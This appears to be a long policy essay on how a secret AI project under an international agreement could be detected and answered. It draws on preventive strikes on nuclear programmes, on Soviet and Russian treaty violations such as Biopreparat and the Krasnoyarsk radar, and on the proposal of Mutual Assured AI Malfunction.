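Levy, in *Preventive War*, describes the logic of preventive attacks as "better now than later". A state that expects a rival to become much stronger fights while it still has the advantage. On this account, the states' particular dispute matters less than the shift in power.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most of the large, rapid shifts in power that many theorists have treated as enough to cause a preventive war come from a decision to invest in arms, which a rival can deter. If state A could see perfectly whether its rival B was investing, B would expect an attack before it finished and would not begin, so the threat would keep the peace. If A might miss the investment, B may be tempted to finish in secret and present A with the result. A knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and some of the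 states it attacks will not have been building anything.

A simple example shows how common such mistakes could be. Suppose A loses 20 by attacking and would lose 100 if B succeeded, attacks always work, and A has no evidence about whether B is building. A gains by attacking if it thinks the chance that B is building is above 20 per cent. As in Tsebelis's inspection game, the stable outcome is for B to build just often enough to leave A undecided, which here is 20 per cent of the time. Four out of five attacks therefore hit an innocent state. If attacks worked only half the time, A's threshold would rise to 40 per cent, and three out of five attacks would hit an innocent state. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that more effective preventive attacks are more likely to hit states that are not arming.

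Their main historical example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a summary of their argument in Political Violence at a Glance, also mentions Iran, which has always said that its nuclear programme is peaceful. Iran would say so whether or not it was true, so its rivals learn very little from the claim.

### Osirak and the programme that followed

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, and wanted to attack before Iraq loaded the fuel because bombing a working reactor could spread radiation. The target was easy to find because Iraq had declared the reactor and accepted inspections there.

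It was harder to tell whether Iraq's Osirak reactor belonged to a weapons programme. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no secret nuclear weapons programme until the attack provoked one. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the reactor's nuclear complex after the attack.

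But the attack also slowed Iraq down. Without the reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which Braut-Hegghammer describes as a harder and slower way to make a bomb. The programme was also badly run. Even so, a decade after the attack Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. The war that followed its invasion of Kuwait stopped the programme, and inspectors later found important nuclear sites that the coalition's bombing planners had not known about.

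Defenders of the attack say that the slower route left Saddam without a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics answer that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if Iraq had tried. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence supports the critics to the extent that Israel did not interrupt a weapons programme already under way, but it can't show that Saddam would never have started one. The attack seems to have removed one possible route to a bomb and made Iraq much more determined to find another.

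The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run. Under an AI agreement, a strike based on a false alarm could likewise provoke a real violation. If A bombed a cryptocurrency mine in B, B's leaders might conclude that keeping the agreement had not protected them and that they needed a secret project.

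### Al-Kibar and the value of saying nothing

Israel attacked a second reactor on 6 September 2007, at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Syria had not declared this one. North Korea had helped to build it, and Israel had obtained photographs of its interior. American analysts were confident that it was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for separating plutonium. President Bush had declined an Israeli request to bomb it, preferring diplomacy.

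*The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, warns that such attacks may bring international penalties, or retaliation that grows into a full war. It adds that waiting may turn out better, because the hostile government could fall or give up its programme, as Libya's did.

Israel reduced the danger of war by not admitting to the attack until 2018. This let Syria deny that it had lost anything important, and President Assad did not have to choose between retaliating and looking weak in public. Syria did not strike back. It cleared the rubble, put up a new building on the site and, as far as anyone knows, never rebuilt the reactor. In 2014 the Islamic State group captured much of the surrounding province, and supporters of the attack often cite this as a reason to be glad that no reactor was there.

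Israel's raid on Syria is the strongest case for a preventive strike. Israel identified the site correctly, one raid destroyed it, and Syria lacked the expertise to replace it alone. Syria had also been hiding something real, and could let the matter drop by denying it. An innocent state would have less reason to keep quiet about an attack.

Keeping an attack secret harms an agreement because outsiders can't check the evidence behind it. Secrecy also conflicts with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which requires a state taking Protective Action to publish its target and say what would make it stop. Publication gives B some assurance, but it also makes B's humiliation public. A would have to choose between the draft's safeguards and the discretion that helped avoid a war in 2007.

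### Stuxnet and deniable damage

Sabotage may achieve some of the same delay with less risk of retaliation. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010 and widely attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility. Iran removed about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges around the time of the attack.

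Any delay Stuxnet caused was temporary. Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. Some American officials thought the sabotage had delayed Iran by as much as two years, but outside analysts were more sceptical. The production figures alone can't show how long the delay was, because Iran might have expanded even faster without Stuxnet.

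Deniable sabotage is also a poor way to influence B's decisions. If B thinks its machines broke down by themselves, it has no reason to fear a penalty for continuing. If B discovers the sabotage, it will inspect its equipment more carefully and may begin to blame A for ordinary faults. A may not know how much damage it has done. These problems matter more if A wants B to give up the project than if A only wants to gain a few months, perhaps for negotiations or better defences.

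### Iran after June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran's enrichment was publicly known and the attackers knew where the main sites were, but there was a dispute about what Iran meant to do with them. According to Just Security's *Why War, Why Now*, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. President Trump dismissed her assessment.

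The governments involved then disagreed about the damage. Fortune (2025) covered an early report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that estimated a setback of a few months. Trump said the sites were "totally destroyed" and that Iran would never rebuild them. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed to have ruined the whole programme.

A year later the American estimate lay between those positions. Before the attack, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they put the time at nine to twelve months, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that the estimate had not changed after two further months of war, in which Israel hit several more nuclear facilities. These figures describe how long Iran would need if it decided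 to build a bomb, not whether it was trying to.

The delay was probably short mainly because of the uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent before the attack, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan that appear to have survived, according to an agency report described by The Express Tribune (2026). To set the programme back significantly, the attackers would have to destroy or remove the stockpile, according to Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026).

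Inspectors had known where that material was. Before June 2025 they visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By mid-November 2026 they could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium, so the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all of it in peaceful use.

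On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that no inspector has ever seen the plant and that its exact location is still unconfirmed.

Access recovered for a while. In November 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its Board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had spared (IAEA, 2025). By then, UN sanctions had returned under the snapback procedure. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and starting a longer war. Since then inspectors have been able to visit the Bushehr nuclear power plant but none of the bombed sites. In September the agency's Board voted 23 to 3, with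 eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.

In November an Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out IAEA access to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He suspected that the agency wanted to see how well American weapons had worked. The trade-off between transparency and security is acute here, because an inspector's measurements of the remaining damage would also show an attacker where to aim next. The United States has deepened the suspicion by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran also complains that military action has twice followed the agency's findings.

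It is unclear whether Iran responded to the bombing by trying harder in secret. Grossi told the Security Council in October that remote monitoring had found no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, but that such monitoring was no substitute for access, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. The absence of repairs is only mildly reassuring, because a government that feared more bombing would be unlikely to put a secret programme at known sites.

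The attacks may therefore have lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb but made an attempt harder to detect early. Suppose inspectors would have noticed a rush to build a bomb within two weeks, while intelligence agencies working without them would need eight months. Before the attacks, the United States would have had two and a half to five and a half months to respond. With Iran needing nine to twelve months, the United States would have only one to four. The eight-month figure is invented, and American or Israeli spies may detect an attempt much sooner. But anyone who counts the extra six months as a gain should also subtract any delay in detection caused by the loss of inspections.

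The fighting has not ended either, and whatever the attacks did to Iran's nuclear programme, the attackers do not yet feel able to stop. The most intense period was over by April, but AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026) reported that the United States struck again in June and that Iran fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan. Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026) reported another round in November. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that in early December the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, Iran insisted that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, and oil cost well over 30 per cent more than before the war. Trump said that a deal was no longer necessary and that new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

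### What the wider record can support

States have attacked nuclear programmes more often than these famous cases suggest. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons.

Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom*, compared attacks on nuclear programmes from the Second World War through the raid on al-Kibar, including the Allied attacks on heavy-water production in occupied Norway and the bombing of reactors during the Iran–Iraq War. For each, they estimated how soon the target could have built a bomb without the attack, based on what is known about how long the necessary technology takes to build. They found that attacks had sometimes delayed a programme, but thought that many of the conditions behind past successes were unlikely to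 apply in future.

The sample is small, and Iraq appears in it several times. Each estimate of a delay also depends on a guess about what would have happened without the attack. So A can't take a success rate from the study, though it is good reason to reject the claim that attacks never work.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's companion study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack when they expected the other side to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not reliably deter them. Since the targets were unusually hostile governments, their reactions may be a poor guide to how a less hostile government would respond to an attack.

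It is more useful to distinguish targets by how advanced their programs already are. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief based on Braut-Hegghammer's research, warns that a state with advanced capabilities may intensify its efforts after an attack and move them underground, while the attacker has a false sense of security. Syria had one reactor and depended on foreign help, whereas Iran had thousands of trained people, a domestic industry and a stockpile. In AI, the United States and China are both much closer to Iran than to Syria.

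### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other unless the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the state using force is defending itself against an armed attack. Many governments and lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is clearly imminent, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may appear years later. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel for the Osirak raid.

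A secret training run would be even harder to describe as an armed attack. In the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an actual or imminent armed attack. If they are right, the United States could not claim self-defence if it bombed a Chinese data centre.

Corn and Jensen find more legal room for sabotage by computer. They think corrupting an AI system's training data would probably not amount to force. It could still break the rule against coercive intervention if the saboteur meant to dictate another state's choices, and they say lawyers would have to judge each case separately. The law here is unsettled. Many people argue that Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed equipment, but no state has officially made that claim.

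The more openly A uses sabotage to make B obey the agreement, the more the sabotage looks like coercion. An AI treaty might help by recording each party's consent to certain actions in advance, as the draft by Scher and colleagues tries to do. Lawyers would probably dispute whether B could withdraw that consent once A had accused it of a violation.

### What an attack would leave of an AI project

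A large data centre is in some ways an easier target than an enrichment plant. It needs a steady supply of electricity and a way to get rid of its heat, while uranium stored in a tunnel needs almost nothing. B would have to solve both problems to put a data centre under a mountain. Damage to the power supply or cooling can stop the work even if most of the chips survive.

Large training runs also stop often because of ordinary faults. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day, during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Developers expect interruptions, so they regularly save copies of the partly trained model and restart from the latest one. Sabotage would be hard to distinguish from ordinary faults, but the same precautions would also limit its effect.

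The finished model is the closest thing in AI to Iran's uranium, which inspectors can't now locate. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 200 gigabytes, so it fits on a single drive, and B could send it over a one-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. Once B had a copy elsewhere, destroying the original site would not eliminate the model, and A could never be sure that it had found every copy.

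The table considers an attack on the suspected building in B, with its 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| What the project needs | What the attack destroys | What decides how soon B recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | most of it | whether B has room in other data centres |
| Chips | those still in the building | how many B owns elsewhere or can buy |
| Trained or partly trained model | nothing, if B has stored a copy elsewhere | the time needed to load the copy onto other chips |
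| Methods and experience | nothing, as long as the staff survive | whether the same people go on working |

Suppose B is 60 days into a 100-day training run when A destroys the building. If B has saved a copy of the model elsewhere every day, it loses at most a day of training. If B can then find only half as many chips, the remaining 40 days of work take 80. The attack therefore delays the run by about six weeks, plus the time B needs to set up the new site.

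Whether B can replace the lost chips matters more than the damage to the building. In the earlier example, B owned a million H100-equivalents and added 50,000 a month. The attack would destroy 1 per cent of its chips, which six days of new deliveries would replace. If inspectors were watching B's declared chips and the other parties had stopped new sales, replacing the lost chips in secret could take much longer. An attack is therefore more useful alongside working chip controls than in place of them. But B might respond by expelling the inspectors, as North Korea did after losing its oil supply, and B's declared chips would then be unmonitored.

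Better algorithms would also shorten the delay. If the computing needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year, as in the earlier example, a project that lost half its chips could do as much as before with the remaining half after about eight months. AI researchers who lost their cluster could keep testing ideas on a few chips while they waited for more, whereas Iraq's scientists needed years of industrial work to replace the Osirak reactor with another route to the bomb.

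These figures are most discouraging for attacks on small hidden sites. They are less discouraging for attacks on a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, because B could not easily replace or hide that much equipment. But B might be able to build a new site quickly. The American company xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months in 2024, using an existing factory building. The length of the delay would therefore depend mainly on whether chips are scarce. Nobody knows whether dangerous AI needs that many chips, so it is unclear how much the delay would matter.

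B can also prepare before any attack. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert strikes on advanced AI projects. A state can protect its sites by strengthening or hiding them and by making the work easy to resume. It can threaten to retaliate, though this is difficult when the attacker might be anonymous. It can also reassure its rivals, for example by being open about its work. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, which may be quite different from what the AI can do.

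An agreement that relies on strikes gives states less reason to reassure each other, because declaring a data centre also reveals a possible target. Even if B were complying, it might reasonably spread its chips over many small sites, bury its power lines and keep copies of its models in secret places. A would then see B hiding its chips and have more reason to suspect it.

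## What happened when the suspected violator was a nuclear power

Israel could bomb a reactor in Iraq or Syria without risking its own destruction, but the United States and China would each risk nuclear retaliation by attacking the other. The closest precedents are American accusations against the Soviet Union and, later, Russia.

Roberts (2001) revisited Iklé's question 40 years later and found that governments had acquired many political, military and economic tools for responding to violations. He also assigned the UN Security Council a large role in enforcement. But the Council can't act against a permanent member, which would veto the decision, so when the United States suspected one of violations, it had to rely on protests, publicity, bargaining and its own weapons programmes.

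### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft had provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators left it out. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Soviet leaders, at about the time they signed the convention, began a large new programme that used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. Five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants took part, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 as a civilian cover.

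The first strong suspicion came from an accident. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory and asked for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, considered that explanation plausible. Meselson could not investigate in the city until 1992. His team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

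David Kelly, a British specialist who went on all the later inspection visits, told the rest of the story in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had collected a great deal of intelligence about the programme, but their leaders did not act on it until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in late 1989. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher then confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited a joint team to visit.

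The two sides spent so long negotiating the terms that Soviet officials had time to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes that Pasechnik had described. At one, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At another, technicians said they were working on smallpox, but their superiors then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said the milling machines were for grinding salt.

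After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered the programme to stop, and in 1992 he publicly admitted that it had violated the convention. He also acknowledged that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, according to the Jamestown Foundation. That September, Russia promised Britain and the United States unlimited access to its non-military biological sites. The three governments left military sites to working groups, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. They never agreed on terms for access to those sites.

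The visits of 1993 and 1994 covered only four Russian sites. Kelly reports that Russia defined a site by its legal owner, so the visitors had to give up another site on their list to see the building next door. They still found large production equipment in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons, but nobody at the time could establish whether the programme had ended.

Russia also insisted on visits in return. Its inspectors went to two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The experience turned American drug companies against inspections, and Kelly thinks their opposition contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a verification protocol for the convention. AI companies might react the same way if China demanded to see their data centres in exchange for opening its own.

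The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from Russia's foreign minister that the Americans never answered. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials again said that the Soviet work had been purely defensive. Russia denies having any illegal programme today, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, and its military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders.

### Yellow rain

While Biopreparat expanded in secret, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a different violation, which probably never happened. From the mid-1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos reported that aircraft were spraying their villages with poison, often a yellow liquid that fell like rain. Similar reports followed from Cambodia and Afghanistan. American diplomats protested privately to the Soviet, Vietnamese and Laotian governments in 1979, and made their evidence public after all three rejected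 the charge (Tucker, 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that samples from the region contained high levels of three fungal toxins, and accused the Soviet Union of supplying them.

The evidence looked fairly strong at first. Refugees and resistance groups had reported 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths in Laos by the end of 1981. Two American university laboratories found the toxins in samples from supposed attacks. The reported symptoms seemed to match the toxins' effects, and defectors described Soviet help with chemical weapons.

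In January 1982, a British government scientist examined a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Meselson and others suspected that bees were the source. In *The Yellow Rain Affair*, Meselson and Robinson (2008) describe a 1984 field trip to Thailand during which wild honeybees, flying too high to be seen easily, covered an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow droppings. Refugees shown bee droppings on leaves identified them as the poison.

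The toxin findings also proved unreliable. A US Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no toxins in any of them. Neither it nor a British laboratory found toxins even in the sample for which the University of Minnesota had reported its highest level. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with large amounts of the same toxins, so it could have contaminated the samples. A 1987 report from US military medical intelligence listed positive results for 24 of 146 people tested as unexposed controls.

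The witnesses were also less reliable than they had seemed. American interviewers had asked to meet only people who claimed to have seen attacks, and then put leading questions to them. When a new government team checked the stories, starting in 1983, some witnesses said they were repeating what others had told them. One resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, but had never seen one.

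Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins could disappear from leaves within a week, so laboratories that tested old samples would miss them. They also asked why bees that had always lived in the region should cause alarm only where Soviet allies were fighting rebels. Tucker considers the matter unresolved and thinks the attackers may have used some other chemical. That is possible, but little of Haig's actual charge has held up. The US government has never withdrawn the charge, and repeated it in its reports on Soviet compliance from 1984 to 1987, according to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987).

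In late 1983, American officials said that lethal yellow rain attacks had fallen sharply because the Soviet Union had yielded to pressure. If there were no attacks to begin with, pressure could not have reduced them. Historians might now cite the case as proof that publicity works if scientists had not investigated the allegations.

Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defends the accusation by arguing that waiting for scientific proof could have cost thousands of lives. Tucker accepts that a government may voice concern when a violation seems more likely than not, but he wants proof close to the standard of a criminal trial before it asks other governments for sanctions. The United States acted on weaker evidence than that in 1998, when it fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after the bombing of two American embassies. It did so partly because a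 single soil sample seemed to show chemical weapons work, though no other laboratory had confirmed the result. The evidence against the Soviet Union was no weaker, but the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and the United States responded with a speech rather than an attack.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. It required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a radar deep inside could also help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed north-east across Soviet territory, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's archive. The Reagan administration judged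 it "almost certainly" a violation.

Soviet officials couldn't deny that the building existed, so they said it was for tracking objects in space. In a private note from December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev admitted that the antenna's direction broke the treaty. Another Soviet paper, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, accused the United States of a similar breach with its radar at Thule in Greenland.

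The United States insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. In August 1988 it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until then, and said it might declare a material breach, which would give it legal grounds to leave the ABM Treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). Moscow sought a compromise. It offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would keep to the treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). It also proposed giving the radar an international staff, and later turning it into a space research centre. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, suggested that experts list the equipment and remove only the parts that broke the treaty, according to an American memo published by the Office of the Historian.

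One ambassador complained that the dispute had become a matter of "face" and that the Americans were determined to force an admission (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). In September 1989 Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar without conditions, and in October Shevardnadze publicly admitted it was "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Dismantling began the following spring (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

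The Americans were right that the radar was a violation, but they may have been wrong to fear that it was part of a nationwide missile defence. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), Shevardnadze told US Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar, and that the Soviet Union had put it in the wrong place for convenience and to save money. Katayev's private note also describes it as covering the direction from which missiles might come.

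### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. It gives the INF Treaty 53.74, one of the highest scores, and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. But the INF inspections ended in 2001, and after that each side had to rely on its own intelligence.

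American officials came to believe Russia had been testing a forbidden cruise missile since about 2008. They raised the issue privately with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014, but did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017 or explain the main evidence until November 2018. The treaty let states test missiles meant for use at sea from fixed launchers on land. According to US intelligence, Russia first fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look legal alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

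Russia at first said it didn't know which missile the Americans meant. It later acknowledged the missile, the 9M729, but said its range was only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's launch tube to foreign military officers, but nobody could judge the range from the tube. Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty, saying that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

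The Obama administration responded to Russia's 9M729 missile with talks and publicity. The Trump administration added sanctions on two Russian companies in 2017 and began research on an American missile of the same range. With the support of its NATO allies, it gave notice in February 2019 and left the INF Treaty that August, but Russia kept the missile. Less than three weeks after leaving, the United States tested its own ground-launched cruise missile.

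Supporters and critics of withdrawal both had fair arguments. Supporters said that the treaty now restrained only the United States. China, which had never joined, also had many missiles of this kind. Critics replied that leaving freed Russia to deploy the missile openly and gave up the legal basis for demanding its removal.

### What each response achieved

| Case | Suspicion | Public accusation | Main responses | Outcome |
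|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | 1979 | 1980 | private protest, visits | admission in 1992, military sites still closed |
| Yellow rain | 1978 | 1980–1981 | private protest, publicity, a UN inquiry | charge neither confirmed nor withdrawn |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1983 | 1983 | publicity, linkage to new treaties | admission in 1989, dismantling from 1990 |
| 9M729 missile | by 2013 | 2014 | talks, sanctions, matching, withdrawal | treaty ended in 2019, Russia kept the missile |

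Private protest alone did not end any of these alleged violations, but the famous disputes are the ones that private talks failed to settle. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) notes that most American complaints under the ABM Treaty concerned points the treaty left unclear, and the two governments negotiated agreed statements to clarify them.

Publicity made an accusation harder to keep denying when other people could check the facts, as with the radar, but it had much less effect when the accuser kept its best evidence secret. In the yellow rain case, publicity also made it hard for American officials to drop their charge.

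Linking compliance to another deal had the best result in the table. Asia Times credits steady American pressure for the radar's demolition, and Shevardnadze said that dismantling it would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to a strategic arms agreement (Los Angeles Times (1989)). But linkage only works on a state that wants the other deal. In the mid-1990s the United States had other aims in Russia that it was more likely to achieve, and Kelly says these competed with the biological inspections for attention.

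Matching has an advantage over the other responses because A can do it without proving anything or persuading anyone. Suppose B has secretly trained AI for a year on 10,000 H100-equivalents. If A switched 100,000 of its declared chips to the same work, it would equal B's total computation in about five weeks. If B expected this, it would have less reason to start a small secret project. But B could respond by switching its declared chips too, and a second project adds to the danger if nobody knows how to control very capable AI.

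### Why the radar came down

The radar was visible from 1983, and the Americans complained about it from the start, but their complaints achieved very little for the first five years. Then the Soviet leadership's priorities changed. Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing strategic weapons, and the radar had become an obstacle to it.

But political change can't explain everything, because the same government behaved very differently over biological weapons. Pasechnik defected the same autumn Shevardnadze admitted the radar violation. Little more than a year later, Soviet officials were telling visitors about grinding salt. The obvious difference is that everyone could see the radar, while only insiders could describe what happened in the laboratories.

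Differences between the two cases limit the comparison. The radar was unfinished and in the wrong place, so the Soviet armed forces lost little by giving it up. The biological programme was working, secret and much more shameful to admit, and American pressure over it was less consistent. Still, the pattern suggests that exposure and pressure together can persuade a nuclear power to give up something it no longer values much, once its leaders want something else more. The United States had good evidence about the 9M729 missile and applied pressure, but Russia's leaders seem to have wanted the missile more than the treaty.

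Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, draw a harsher conclusion from the Soviet and Russian record. They expect China to sign an AI agreement and cheat, while American courts hold American companies to it. Moscow did break three agreements in these four cases, and the United States went without ground-launched intermediate-range missiles while Russia built one. But the radar case fits their argument less well, because an adversary that had cheated and lied about it backed down without a war, although that took six years.

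### The violations nobody found

These cases include only violations that somebody discovered. Suppose states committed ten serious violations, five as visible as the radar and five as well hidden as Biopreparat. If monitors found 90 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second, the record would contain, on average, 4.5 visible violations and one hidden one. More than 80 per cent of the known cases would be visible, although half of all the violations were hidden. Historians would overestimate how easily states detect cheating and, if visible violations are easier to reverse, how often exposure leads to compliance.

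The biological programme could easily have been missing from the record, or included only as an unproved suspicion. Without Pasechnik, the main public evidence in 1990 would have been an 11-year-old anthrax outbreak with a plausible innocent explanation.

The record may also understate how well enforcement works because, like the counts of sanctions, it omits violations that the threat of enforcement alone prevented. All four cases involve the same accuser and the same accused, or its successor, so they can't show how China would respond to an American accusation or how the United States would respond to a Chinese one.

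### The closest match to a secret AI project

Satellites could see a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, just as they could see the radar. The radar's position and direction made it illegal, and a photograph could show both. But a photograph of a data centre would not show what its chips were computing, which would determine whether it broke the agreement. A violator might also copy the method behind the 9M729 and reach a forbidden result through steps that each look permitted, for example by splitting a training run between several declared sites.

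A hidden AI project of 10,000 chips would most resemble the Soviet biological programme. It could use ordinary equipment in ordinary buildings behind a civilian cover, and an inspector who arrived after a long negotiation might find only a plausible story. The best evidence would probably come from an insider.

The Soviet case suggests that insiders could take much longer to expose a project than the earlier example implied. In that example, 300 insiders had a 78 per cent chance of exposing the project within a year. Biopreparat existed for about 16 years before Pasechnik defected. If 5,000 people in the programme knew enough to expose it (an invented figure, and perhaps a low one), that is one decisive defection in 80,000 person-years. At that rate, 300 insiders would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of exposing an AI project in a year.

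The real chance today is probably higher, since Soviet scientists could rarely travel and had no phones or computer networks for a foreign agency to break into. But a government running a secret AI project could restore some of those restrictions for a few hundred people. It would also need to keep its secret for much less time, perhaps months instead of the many years the Soviet Union needed.

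## How acting on suspicion of a secret AI project could lead to war

When the United States suspected another nuclear power of cheating, it went no further than protests, publicity, bargaining and matching weapons. It never bombed the Soviet Union's Biopreparat facilities or its radar at Krasnoyarsk. Some strategists expect AI to be different, because a government might use force if it thought a rival's project would end in domination by that rival or in an AI that nobody controlled.

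*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) turned this expectation into the most developed proposal for coercing a rival without reliable inspections. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They claim that great powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished.

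They rank the possible attacks from least to most severe. The mildest is spying on developers' messages and phones. The next is covert sabotage, in which bribed or blackmailed insiders tamper with a model, or hackers make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants follow, then missiles, and finally threats against things that have nothing to do with AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

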